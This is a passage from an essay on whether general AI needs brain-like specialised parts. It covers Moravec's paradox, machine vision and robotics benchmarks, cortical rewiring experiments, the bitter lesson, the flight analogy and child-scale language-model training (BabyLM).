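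Cannell argues that the brain is close to the best possible design for its power and size, but he limits this claim to tasks that mattered during evolution, such as vision. In a footnote, he accepts that the case for the brain's circuits being inefficient at recent tasks, such as multiplying large numbers, is "quite strong". This concession is important for predicting how fast a machine could work, because programming, accounting and engineering are also recent.

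The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox as a general rule. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he argues that nobody has tested it and that it reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, get little attention, so the remaining examples will seem to follow the rule even if there is no overall pattern. He concludes that the paradox can't predict which problems will be hard for AI.

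His objection works well against the slogan but less well against the hardware explanation of why people are bad at arithmetic, because that explanation does not depend on what researchers chose to study. If the hardware explanation is right, machine vision should also improve as computers get faster. Moravec reported that this had begun. After 1990, the computers available to robot researchers became a thousand times faster within about ten years, and robots started to map offices and drive across countries.

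### A sense for code

Yudkowsky gives an evolutionary reason to expect that a machine without good perceptual systems would be at a disadvantage even in abstract work. The senses existed long before reasoning, so evolution built reasoning on top of them, and imagining a scene activates some of the same visual areas as looking at one. He also notes that early AI researchers tried to build intelligence without senses and failed. But he admits that this proves little by itself, since their systems also lacked other human features, such as two legs.

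In the same work, he argues more optimistically that a machine could have a "codic cortex", a system that perceives code the way the visual cortex perceives scenes. Human programmers have no such sense. They have to reason about code abstractly, and the number of bugs in ordinary software suggests that this suits them badly. He expects that an AI with a codic cortex might outperform human programmers even if its general intelligence were still fairly primitive.

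In an online message, *What is a codic cortex?* (2000), he insisted that the analogy with the visual cortex was exact. The system would notice small features of code, then larger features made of those, and pass them on to the rest of the mind. It would not design programs or pursue goals. For example, two programs may compute the Fibonacci numbers (each the sum of the two before it), one with a loop and the other with a function that calls itself. The two texts look different, but a sense for code would perceive the same procedure in both, just as people see the same chess pawn whichever way it is tilted.

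Perceiving code through a dedicated sense would be easier for a machine than vision in one respect, because the machine would have the exact, complete code, whereas the visual system has to work out which objects produced the light that reached the eye. It would be harder in another respect. A slightly altered photograph still shows the same scene, but changing a single character can make a program crash or do the opposite of what it did before. Yudkowsky acknowledged this problem and called the task very challenging.

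He suggested starting with the game of Go, an easier domain, and the idea has worked there. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, contained a network that took the board position as input and selected moves. Playing its choices directly, without calculating any moves ahead, won 85% of games against one of the best freely available Go programs. However, people also develop an intuitive sense for Go, so it is not a domain where they lack one entirely.

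DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that machines can acquire something like perception where people have none, and that the gain in speed can be very large. Nobody can look at a list of several hundred amino acids and see what shape the protein will take, and determining a shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments measure them, usually within minutes or hours. However, it is a narrow system that can't reason about anything else.

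Language models have come part of the way toward this kind of perception for code, without a special module for it. In the Bun rewrite described earlier, copies of Claude wrote the code within hours but needed most of the 11 days to make it work. A programmer who saw errors as easily as people see a crooked picture would have corrected the code in far less time. The rewrite is therefore good evidence that language models write code fluently, but weaker evidence that they perceive it in the way Yudkowsky described.

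### What thinking borrows from vision

Reading is the best-documented case of a recent skill that uses older brain areas for perception. Writing is about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a brain area for it. Yet literate people all have a patch in the left visual cortex that responds strongly to written words, in nearly the same place whether they read English, Hebrew or Chinese. Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed in 2007 that learning to read reuses an area that was already good at recognising small shapes and the junctions between lines.

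They and their colleagues later scanned 63 adults, some of whom had never learned to read. The better a person could read, the more strongly the patch responded to writing. Its response to faces was slightly weaker in readers, which suggests that reading competes with face recognition for space.

A machine does not need to copy this arrangement. People read with their visual system because text reaches them as light. A language model receives text directly as tokens, so it doesn't need to recognise written words visually.

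Studies of blind people test more directly whether abstract thought needs vision. Marina Bedny and her colleagues found in 2011 that parts of the visual cortex process language in people who were born blind. Like the brain's usual language areas, these parts were more active when participants heard sentences than when they heard lists of unconnected words or meaningless speech. This activity seems to be useful, because in an earlier experiment by Amir Amedi and others, magnetic pulses that disrupted the visual cortex caused blind people to make more mistakes when thinking of a verb to go with a noun.

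Brain tissue that processes vision in most people can do something quite different. People blind from birth use language fluently, so language does not depend on a working visual system, though it may depend on some other inherited structure.

Mathematics is a harder test because many mathematicians say they think in pictures. In a 2018 study, Marie Amalric, Isabelle Denghien and Dehaene scanned three professional mathematicians, one blind from birth and two since childhood, as they judged spoken mathematical statements. The three used largely the same network of brain areas as sighted mathematicians, including parts of the parietal lobe that deal with number and space. Their visual cortex was also active, perhaps because it had taken on new work or because they were forming mental images.

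Three people are a small sample, but an example from the history of mathematics supports the finding. Bernard Morin, blind from the age of six, helped to show how a sphere can be turned inside out without tearing or creasing if its surface can pass through itself, a problem that demands great spatial imagination.

Blind mathematicians show that advanced mathematics does not need sight. But blind people still learn about space through touch and movement, and the spatial areas of their brains develop, so advanced mathematics may still depend on spatial circuits.

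AlphaGeometry2, a Google DeepMind system described in 2025, solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best school-age mathematicians. It works from formal statements and numerical coordinates rather than drawings. A language model generates extra points and lines, and a second program derives what follows from them. The system solved 42 of 50 problems set between 2000 and 2024, while the average gold medallist would have solved about 41. In geometry, at least, a machine can match very good human performance using algebra and search instead of spatial intuition.

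The substitution may not work everywhere. Competition problems are stated precisely, but an engineer judging whether a machine will fit through the door of a crowded workshop first has to get the geometry from the scene. An AI would need vision to do the same.

### How well machines see

Researchers once treated object recognition as the central problem of machine vision. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand categories, a program gets credit if the right label is among its five best guesses. Cannell puts human accuracy on this test at about 75% without training and up to 95% with it. Networks matched the trained human level around 2017 and had reached about 99% by 2021. They did this without copying the human visual system, though their early layers came to resemble it.

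Recognising objects is only part of seeing. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi et al., 2024) tested four leading models that answer questions about images. The questions included whether two circles overlap, how often two lines cross and which letter in a word has a ring around it. The models averaged less than 60% accuracy.

Later tests show a similar gap in other skills. ClockBench, from September 2025, tests whether models can read the time on unusual clock faces. *BabyVision*, from January 2026, contains puzzles that depend as little as possible on language, such as following one line through a tangle. The best model tested on BabyVision scored lower than six-year-old children.

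| Test | Best machine | People |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling photographs (ImageNet, 2021) | 99% | 95% with training |
| Simple lines and shapes (2024) | about 75% | 100% (assumed) |
| Reading clocks (ClockBench, 2025) | 13% | 89% |
| Visual puzzles (*BabyVision*, 2026) | 50% | 94% |

Developers have since replaced the models tested here, and scores on AI tests often rise quickly once the tests attract attention. The figures are best read as evidence that, at the start of 2026, models could still be far better at language than at seeing.

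The cause may not be a lack of perceptual machinery. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues could not inspect the four leading models, but they examined the part that first processes the image in models whose weights are public. Its output contained enough information to answer the questions, but the language part failed to use it. If the same is true of the leading models, better training could fix much of the problem without new kinds of hardware.

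A model can also compensate by doing more computation. Some models now crop and enlarge part of an image and look again, or write a short program to measure something. This makes them more accurate but slower. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning at 50 tokens per second takes 20 seconds to work out something a person sees at a glance. The pessimistic prediction is right to that extent, because work that requires thousands of such glances would cancel much of the machine's speed advantage.

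### Controlling a body

Robots have to perceive and act at the same time, and they can't undo mistakes such as dropping a plate. In October 2026, Zador and colleagues wrote that Moravec's paradox still holds in robotics. AI passes the bar exam, but the most capable robot in a typical home is a vacuum cleaner that bumps into furniture and regularly gets stuck. They attribute part of this gap to differences between human and robot bodies. A human fingertip has about 240 touch sensors per square centimetre, and springy tendons handle some of the control of movement, whereas most robots are rigid and engineers design their bodies and controllers separately.

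Differences in their bodies can't fully explain why people outperform robots at physical tasks. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, competitors wrote software to control a simulated robot in fifty household tasks, such as tidying a room or preparing food. The winning entry earned about 26% of the available points, including credit for partly finished tasks. People had already completed the same tasks by controlling the same simulated robot remotely, to provide training examples, so they were much better than the software at using the same body.

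A shortage of computing power can't be the whole explanation either. In 2000 Moravec expected that by about 2010 a robot with 5 billion instructions per second could be programmed for almost any simple chore. One MI455X is rated at a million times that many operations per second. Even if an instruction is worth many FLOP, by his estimate robots have had access to enough computing power for years. They must mostly lack software and experience, and perhaps hands that can feel.

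Machines do much better at narrower physical tasks. In April 2025 a drone built at Delft University of Technology beat former world champions in a race in Abu Dhabi, using a single camera and a neural network that sent commands straight to the motors. Its developers trained the network in simulation, where a simulated drone could crash as often as necessary.

Driving is a less narrow task, with far more data on human performance. In a 2025 study, Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo employees compared 56.7 million miles driven by the company's cars with the record of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. However, they drive only where the company has prepared detailed maps. They also carry laser scanners that measure the distance to nearby objects directly, so they don't need to infer depth from flat images as the visual cortex does.

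## Whether a general intelligence needs built-in specialised parts

People designed AlphaFold, the racing drone and Waymo's cars for one kind of task each. The brain seems to contain dozens of specialised parts. If a general intelligence needs an equivalent of each one, and engineers have to design them all, AGI will be slow to build. This would be much less of an obstacle if the parts developed by themselves during training.

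The strongest claim about specialised parts is that evolution or an engineer must build them into a mind before learning begins. A weaker claim is that every general intelligence will contain specialised parts, but that a general learning procedure can produce them. Some people doubt that a mind has to divide into parts at all.

Specialised chips, including neuromorphic ones, mainly affect a system's speed and energy use, so they are no evidence that the mind running on them needs specialised parts. The Taalas chip, for example, can run only one model, but that model can converse about almost any subject.

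### Modules from birth

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception and language depend on modules. A module handles one kind of input, works quickly and automatically, and can't use knowledge held elsewhere in the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, so the system that judges length does not seem to use that knowledge. Fodor thought that modules were largely innate.

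Fodor did not think that a module without access to outside knowledge could do general reasoning, because anything people know may turn out to be relevant when they decide what to believe. A fact about plants might even bear on a question about stars. His theory therefore supports built-in parts for seeing and hearing, but not for general reasoning.

Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby extended the idea of modules to the whole mind. Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) quotes their description of the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs", with separate programs for finding food, choosing a mate and watching for predators. One of their arguments is that animals can't learn some things from experience in time to benefit. For example, the harm from having children with a close relative appears only in the children, after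 the animal has already mated.

A well-known argument for built-in specialised parts rests on a logic puzzle. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must say which cards to turn over to check a rule like "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most people get it wrong. But most get it right when the cards represent drinkers in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, although the logic is the same. Cosmides argued that people have an evolved system for catching cheats. The experiment is good evidence that this skill is specialised but weaker evidence that it is innate, because adults have had years of practice with rules about what is allowed.

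The psychologist Gary Marcus has made a similar case for AI. In a 2018 paper he pointed out that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi without human games, had still been given the rules and a procedure for searching through possible moves. Marcus proposed ten things that an AI should have from the start, including ways to represent objects, places, causes and the difference between a kind of thing and an individual. These are far more general than a program for choosing a sexual partner, so someone could accept his whole list and still reject the view that a mind needs many narrowly specialised parts.

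Animals have some innate abilities. A foal walks within hours of birth, too soon to have learned how by trial and error. But people are born helpless, and the abilities an AGI would need for engineering or law are too recent to have evolved separately. Innate structure may matter to people mainly because it lets them learn from less data, in which case a machine with more data could manage with less innate structure.

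### A uniform cortex

Most of the cortex has six layers, with similar types of cells and similar local wiring. Because of this similarity, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that every area performs the same basic operation, and that areas do different jobs because they have different connections. On this view, visual cortex processes vision because it receives signals from the eyes.

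The cortex is not perfectly uniform. In 1909 Korbinian Brodmann mapped about fifty areas from differences he could see under a microscope. Sur (2015), in *Cortical Development*, describes areas with distinct connections, cell types and molecules. Such differences could cause an area's specialisation, or they could develop because the area receives a particular kind of input. One way to test this is to change an area's input early in life.

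Sur and his colleagues rerouted visual signals to the auditory cortex in ferrets, which are born before their visual connections are complete. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes how the surgeons destroyed part of one of the eye's normal targets in the midbrain and cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus, the relay station for hearing. Axons from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex.

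The rewired auditory cortex came to resemble visual cortex. In *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets* (1992), Roe, Pallas and colleagues found that some of its cells preferred lines at a particular angle or movement in a particular direction, as cells in the primary visual cortex do. The rewired cells responded more weakly and more slowly than normal visual cells, and each responded to a larger part of the scene. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (2000), Sharma, Angelucci and Sur found that the cells also formed a map of preferred angles. In a normal map, cells that prefer different angles surround certain points like the blades of a pinwheel. The rewired cortex had only a quarter as many pinwheels per unit area.

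None of this proved that the animals could see with their auditory cortex. Many scientists had assumed that each sensory area always produces its own kind of sensation. If so, a rewired ferret might have heard light as noise. Georgia State University's account of the research compares this to the flashes of light people see when they press on a closed eyelid.

Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested this in 2000 with ferrets that had only one rewired hemisphere. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains the design. The researchers trained the ferrets to go one way when they heard a sound and the other way when a light appeared on the side that the normal hemisphere sees. Then they showed a light on the side that only the rewired hemisphere sees. If the ferrets experienced this light as a sound, they should have gone to the side for sounds, but they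 went to the side for lights.

The researchers also used lesions to check which pathway the ferrets were relying on. *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) reports that the ferrets could still recognise the light as visual after the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay, but not after they destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. With the rewired pathway, the ferrets could also distinguish coarser stripes from finer ones, though they could not see stripes as fine as normal ferrets can.

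*Against cortical reorganisation* argues that the result can be explained without any change in what the auditory cortex does. Noticing a light takes only general signal detection, and the behavioural test did not show that the animals used their new cells to judge angles. This is a fair objection to the claim that one area turned into another, but it gives little support to the view that each area has its own built-in algorithm. If auditory cortex can process light without changing its basic operation, that operation must be fairly general.

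Rewiring also has limits. Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999), in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections*, found that rewiring changed the connections between the two hemispheres but not the pattern of connections from the thalamus to the cortex. Cannell suggests that crude surgery may explain the ferrets' imperfect vision, but auditory cortex may also be less suited to seeing, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Vision and hearing both involve finding patterns in signals from a sheet of receptors, so the ferrets are weaker evidence that the same tissue could learn to plan or to understand language.

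### Cannell's general learner

Cannell concludes that the brain learns all its important mental procedures, and that only the learning and reward systems, a rough initial layout and a small set of simple circuits are innate. He cites blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Brain scans published in 2011 showed that they process the echoes largely in the visual cortex, which can't have evolved to do this.

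He also argues that the genome is too small to specify the brain's circuits in detail. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes

Identifying each target neuron takes 37 bits, so a list of the brain's 2 × 10¹⁴ connections would take about 7 × 10¹⁵ bits, over a million times more than the genome holds. Genes therefore can't list the connections one by one, but a short set of rules can generate a large and useful structure. Even a few megabytes could describe many inborn preferences, so this calculation rules out a genome that specifies every connection but not one that specifies many specialised parts.

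Cannell's theory also includes specialised parts. Besides the cortex, the brain has a hippocampus that stores recent events and a reward system that assigns value. It also has the basal ganglia, a set of structures that, in his account, direct the rest of the brain as a central processor directs a computer. These parts specialise in different aspects of learning and control rather than in subjects such as faces or tools. Even if the cortex is uniform, then, the whole brain is not, and a machine might need some equivalent of these other structures.

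Speed is another reason for separate parts. Zador and colleagues describe the reflex that keeps a person's gaze steady when the head moves, which acts within about 10 milliseconds, too fast for the cortex to take part. When someone gets new glasses, the cerebellum gradually corrects the reflex over hours or days. A language model running at the usual 50 tokens a second takes 20 milliseconds to write one token, about twice as long as the reflex, so a robot controlled by such a model would benefit from a small, fast system for keeping its balance. Speed is a strong argument for separate parts in robots, but a weaker one for systems that don't need to react so quickly, such as one that writes legal opinions.

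### Why areas sit in the same place

The locations of cortical areas vary very little from person to person. Cannell concedes that this seems to favour innate modules, since one might expect more variation if cortex can learn almost anything.

Much of the layout has a simpler explanation. According to *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry*, the cortex begins as a sheet with common features throughout. Chemical signals, some stronger at one end of the sheet than the other, then divide it into regions, and neural activity helps shape the finer structure of each. The fibres from the eyes arrive at the back of the head in everyone, so even a completely general learner would learn to see there.

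This explanation doesn't cover areas for particular kinds of objects, since no separate nerve carries information about faces. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and their colleagues reported that macaques they had raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face areas, though they did develop areas for hands. But a 2020 study by Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and others found that when people blind from birth felt 3D-printed models, a brain area in about the usual place responded more strongly to faces than to other objects.

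The two results are compatible if genes fix the long-range connections that make a location suitable for faces, and the ability to recognise them comes from experience of some kind. Zador and colleagues describe development similarly, with a genome that specifies several brain areas and an overall pattern of connections. They propose that AI developers should also start from a structured network instead of random weights, so that it needs less training.

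### Specialised parts that nobody designed

Artificial networks offer a cleaner test than animals because researchers know exactly what a network contained before learning began. In 2022 Katharina Dobs, Kanwisher and two colleagues trained one network to identify faces, another to recognise objects and a third to do both. The networks trained on a single task did poorly on the other, while the third did well on both. When the researchers disabled the units in the third network that mattered most for faces, this damaged face recognition far more than object recognition. Disabling the units that mattered most for objects had the opposite effect, which showed that training had split the network into two largely separate systems.

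A network can develop a separate system for faces without having one built in. Researchers found the same tendency, to varying degrees, for other kinds of pictures. These findings count strongly against the claim that such systems have to be innate. They are weaker evidence that a mind needs them, because training may produce a divided solution even where an undivided one would work.

Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for something similar in 18 language models in 2024. They borrowed a test that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain, which picks out units that respond more to sentences than to strings of meaningless words. Disabling these units badly damaged the models' language, whereas disabling the same number of randomly chosen units did not. The researchers also searched for units specialised in reasoning and in understanding other people, and found them in some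 models but not in others. Unless the researchers missed them, a language model can do at least some reasoning without a distinct set of units for it.

Mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few blocks of weights, learn during training which blocks to use. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, treat such designs as an admission that broad ability requires internal specialisation. But the blocks do not necessarily divide the work by subject. Mixtral's developers found no obvious pattern in which blocks handled texts on biology, philosophy and other topics, though grammar and layout seemed to matter. Developers also use these designs simply to save computation.

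Training may even produce a part that connects the others. One theory of the human mind holds that specialised processes share information through a "workspace", whose contents become available to all of them. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported that a trained network had developed a workspace-like structure that nobody designed. If the resemblance holds up, engineers may not have to design this kind of coordination either. Even then, intelligence might not require a workspace, since another network might coordinate its parts differently.

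### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued more generally in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), that researchers should build in only methods for searching and learning, and leave the program to discover the rest. He based this on the history of AI, in which researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. In chess, massive search beat programs built around human strategy. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

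Later work on image recognition partly supports him. For years the best networks were convolutional, meaning they applied the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture. This builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears. In 2020 a Google team tested a network without this feature, based on the design used for language. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images but matched or beat them when trained on 300 million, so the built-in assumption helped only when data were scarce.

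The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that human ingenuity had only shifted to other tasks, such as inventing convolution, choosing the structure of each network and assembling the training data. He also objected that relying on ever more computation is expensive and uses a lot of energy. Marcus's point about AlphaZero is similar, because people also designed search.

These criticisms show that learning cannot start from nothing. But Sutton wanted to keep search and learning, neither of which is a module for a particular subject. The choice of training data is harder to reconcile with his lesson. In a 2025 interview, Sutton doubted that language models are a good example of it, because they depend on text that records human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

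Goldfeder and colleagues accept the lesson but distinguish developers' knowledge of a subject from a system's specialisation in it. They argue that as computing power grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts protein shapes, but the system will still do better if it works only on proteins.

The lesson is also easiest to apply where data are plentiful and success is easy to measure, as in games or labelling photographs. A household robot has much less data to learn from. Engineers who want a useful robot soon may therefore benefit from building in what they know, even if a general method would work better in twenty years.

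### Whether people are general

LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks and a co-author of the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, thinks the word "general" is a mistake. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called human intelligence "actually quite specialized". In a December 2025 podcast, he called general intelligence an illusion. He gave the example of chess, which he said people play badly because they can't remember enough possible continuations. Goldfeder and colleagues add that even Magnus Carlsen is good only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can beat him.

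Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise somewhat. But he says a brain could, in theory, learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. He finds it more telling that people invented chess and airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

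Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have unlimited time or memory, and in practice can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. A method can therefore do well on some problems only by doing worse on others.

The no free lunch theorem is a weak argument against general learners, because most of the problems it averages over have no pattern, like predicting the next digit in a random list, and a useful machine doesn't need to solve those. A learner must make assumptions, but they can be as broad as expecting the future to resemble the past. Many subjects share such regularities, so practice in one can help with another.

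Much of the dispute is over whether to call the range of human abilities wide or narrow, a choice of words that does not affect how hard it is to build an AGI. The two men also agree more about current technology than their exchange suggests. Fortune (2026) reported in January that both doubted that language models alone would lead to human-level intelligence.

The practical disagreement is over whether one system should do everything. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will probably be worse at each than a specialist, because the tasks compete for limited capacity. This can happen, but a large general system may still beat a small specialist. In 2023 the financial company Bloomberg trained a model with 50 billion weights on a mixture of financial and general text. Later that year, other researchers found that GPT-4, which had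 no focus on finance, did better on several of the same financial tests. GPT-4 was probably larger, so the comparison does not show that specialising is useless.

### The argument from flight

Even if training can produce many of the brain's parts, the brain remains far more intricate than any artificial network. Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (January 2021) argues that this intricacy is almost no evidence for or against some people's view that AGI is a long way off, because evolution tends to produce intricate, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would work.

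Kokotajlo argues that human brains would look just as they do now even if a simple network ten times their size, trained for ten times as long, were enough for powerful AI. A brain ten times larger would run into the limits of food and birth described earlier, and a childhood ten times longer would expose children to predators for longer. Evolution would therefore still have favoured instincts and clever circuits that achieved the same ability with less tissue and less experience. Some of the brain's complexity may serve to keep animals interested in food and offspring rather than to make them intelligent.

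Kokotajlo uses the example of birds and aeroplanes. Aeroplanes flew without most of a bird's abilities, and they used far more energy. In the late nineteenth century, people did not understand how birds soared without flapping or kept steady in the air, and a sceptic could have cited this as a reason to think flying machines were far away. Kokotajlo plotted the power of engines relative to their weight, and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle. He thinks the Wright brothers flew first because of their skill, but that progress in engines determined the decade in which powered flight arrived.

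Samuel Langley's failure in 1903 shows the limits of this explanation. His aircraft had an engine of about 52 horsepower that weighed little more than the Wrights' 12-horsepower engine, yet it crashed into the Potomac twice that autumn. The better engine did not make up for a bad design, and the Wrights flew nine days after the second crash. Kokotajlo's argument allows for this, because he claims only that more power makes a working design easier to find.

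An aeroplane counts as a success even though it can't land on a branch or feed itself, but an AGI has to do nearly all of the cognitive work that people do. The argument from flight therefore applies better to AI that is powerful in some fields than to AGI. Aircraft designers also had working gliders before they had good engines, so they already knew that their wings produced lift. Part of the disagreement is whether language models are the equivalent of those gliders.

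Robots are a less encouraging precedent. Electric motors have long produced more power for their weight than muscle does, and robots have for years had access to the computing power that Moravec thought they needed for chores, but a good design is still not easy to find. Kokotajlo himself calls flight weak evidence and would like a study of other attempts to build something that nature had already produced.

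For AI, he suggested that the equivalent of engine power might be the size of the network and the length of its training, with the human brain and a human lifetime as the point to watch. He left both measures vague. If a brain performs Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, thirty years of life amount to

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

The largest training run of 2026, projected earlier at 10²⁷ FLOP, would use a thousand times this much compute. But a model with a trillion weights has only 1/200 as many weights as the brain has synapses by Cannell's estimate. AI has passed the milestone in compute but is far short of it in number of weights, so it is too early to say whether AGI will follow the pattern of flight.

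Kokotajlo accepts that an argument from a brain feature that AI lacks could succeed, but it has to show both that AGI needs the feature and that developers will not find a way to provide it soon after they have enough computing power. An argument from the brain's specialised areas has trouble meeting the second requirement, because artificial neural networks have developed some specialised systems without anyone designing them. He thinks the argument from how little data people need to learn is stronger, though it did not persuade him.

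## Learning from little data

A twelve-year-old speaks a language fluently after hearing fewer than about 100 million words. A large language model is trained on more than 100,000 times as many. Data efficiency is the amount of skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience. Kokotajlo considered people's high data efficiency a better reason than the brain's specialised areas to expect a long wait for AGI. An AGI that needed far more experience than a person does would learn slowly wherever experience is hard to get, however fast it could think.

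### Words heard and words read

Estimates of how many words children hear range from about 1 million a year, in families that talk to them little, to about 10 million a year. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites about 50 million words by the age of five, a rate near the top of this range. Most estimates of the total by age twelve are below 100 million.

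Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). Dividing by the child's total gives

15.6 × 10¹² tokens ÷ 10⁸ words ≈ 156,000

A token is a little shorter than a word, so the ratio in words is closer to 120,000. At 8 million words a year, a child would need about 1.5 million years to hear that much. Qwen 3, a 2025 model family, was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Developers of the strongest current models seldom disclose how much data they used.

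This ratio overstates the gap because the model learns far more than one language. It can explain tax law, write software and translate between a dozen languages, and no twelve-year-old can do all three. About a quarter of Llama 3.1's training text was mathematics and reasoning, 17% was computer code and 8% was in languages other than English.

The ratio also leaves out everything a child learns without words. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell divides a 64-year life into about 10 billion moments of a fifth of a second each. He estimates that the image in each moment carries about 100,000 bits after compression, or 10¹⁵ bits over the whole life. At his figure of 10 bits per word, the 12 trillion words used to train Llama 3.1 carry 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bits. A twelve-year-old who has been awake two-thirds of the time has taken in about that much through the eyes alone.

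Sight can't explain the whole gap, because people blind from birth receive almost none of these bits and still become fluent. Touch and movement may matter more. Zador and colleagues point out that a child spends months picking things up before hearing the word "heavy", whereas a language model learns the word only from the text around it.

Children also influence what they experience. Infants mostly watch at first, then learn what their own actions cause, and later experiment on purpose. Cannell notes that nobody learns by reading paragraphs drawn at random from the internet, most of which repeat what other pages say. He suggests that a small network could pick out informative texts for a larger one to learn from.

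### Training on a child's share of text

BabyLM, an annual contest that began in 2023, tests how well a model performs when trained on about as many words as a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth round. Entrants must train a model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track or 10 million in the Strict-Small track.

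Since 2025 the organisers have also limited each model to about ten readings of its text. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues explain in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that children do not hear the same sentences dozens or hundreds of times, and that unlimited repetition favoured teams with more computers.

BLiMP, one of the main tests, covers 67 grammatical patterns with 1,000 pairs of sentences each. A typical pair is "The keys are on the table" and the incorrect "The keys is on the table." A model scores a point for each pair in which it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing earns 50%. Bazin and colleagues report most of the scores below, and *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports the top score on the 2026 leaderboard as of 6 May.

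| Learner | Training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design | 100 million words | 75% |
| GPT-BERT (2024 winner) | 10 million words | 81% |
| GPT-BERT (2024 winner) | 100 million words | 86% |
| Leading Strict entry, May 2026 | about 100 million words | 81% |
| Individual adults | | about 90% |
| Adults, answers combined | | 96% |

GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. It set its record before the limit on repetition took effect, which may be why the 2026 score is lower. When retrained under the new rules, it still beat every new entry in the 2025 Strict track on the contest's average scores.

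A model can therefore learn most basic grammar from as many words as a child encounters. Training GPT-BERT on ten times as much text raised its score by only five points, and some of the 2025 entries scored about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights that was trained on far more text.

The small models do much worse when they have to keep track of facts. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten leading entries in the Strict-Small track as of 8 September 2026. The entries scored 17 to 29% on a test of where objects are after someone moves them. Guessing among the five possible answers, as in the 2025 version of this test, would score 20%. They scored 36 to 41% on everyday physical knowledge, where guessing would score 37.5%.

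The top entry came from an automated research system that Yang and colleagues built. The entry scored 42.25 overall, against 41.80 for the best entry from another team. The overall score is an average of nine measures, so it doesn't mean that the model has mastered 42% of the language.

Models trained on little data also fail to learn some grammar. To turn "The child who is sleeping can swim" into a question, a speaker has to move "can" to the front. A learner who moved the first auxiliary verb instead would produce "Is the child who sleeping can swim?" That rule works for short sentences, and children seldom hear the longer ones that would prove it wrong, yet they learn the correct rule. Noam Chomsky argued from cases like this that children have innate knowledge of grammar. Bazin and colleagues found that models trained on up to 100 million words hardly do better than chance at forming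 questions.

They also found that more childlike text makes no consistent difference. For example, a model trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children got the same BLiMP score as one trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. They conclude that children and language models learn differently. However, these results do not prove that grammar is innate, because another learning procedure without built-in grammar might succeed.

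Copying other features of childhood has produced mixed results. Charpentier and colleagues report that ordering texts from easy to hard does not reliably help, but choosing them by their effect on the model often does, which supports Cannell's suggestion. Entrants who added pictures have had little success, perhaps partly because of how the contest supplies them. In another experiment, a small model wrote stories and a larger one graded them. With less than a million words of this practice, the small model got better at keeping a story consistent and tracking objects.

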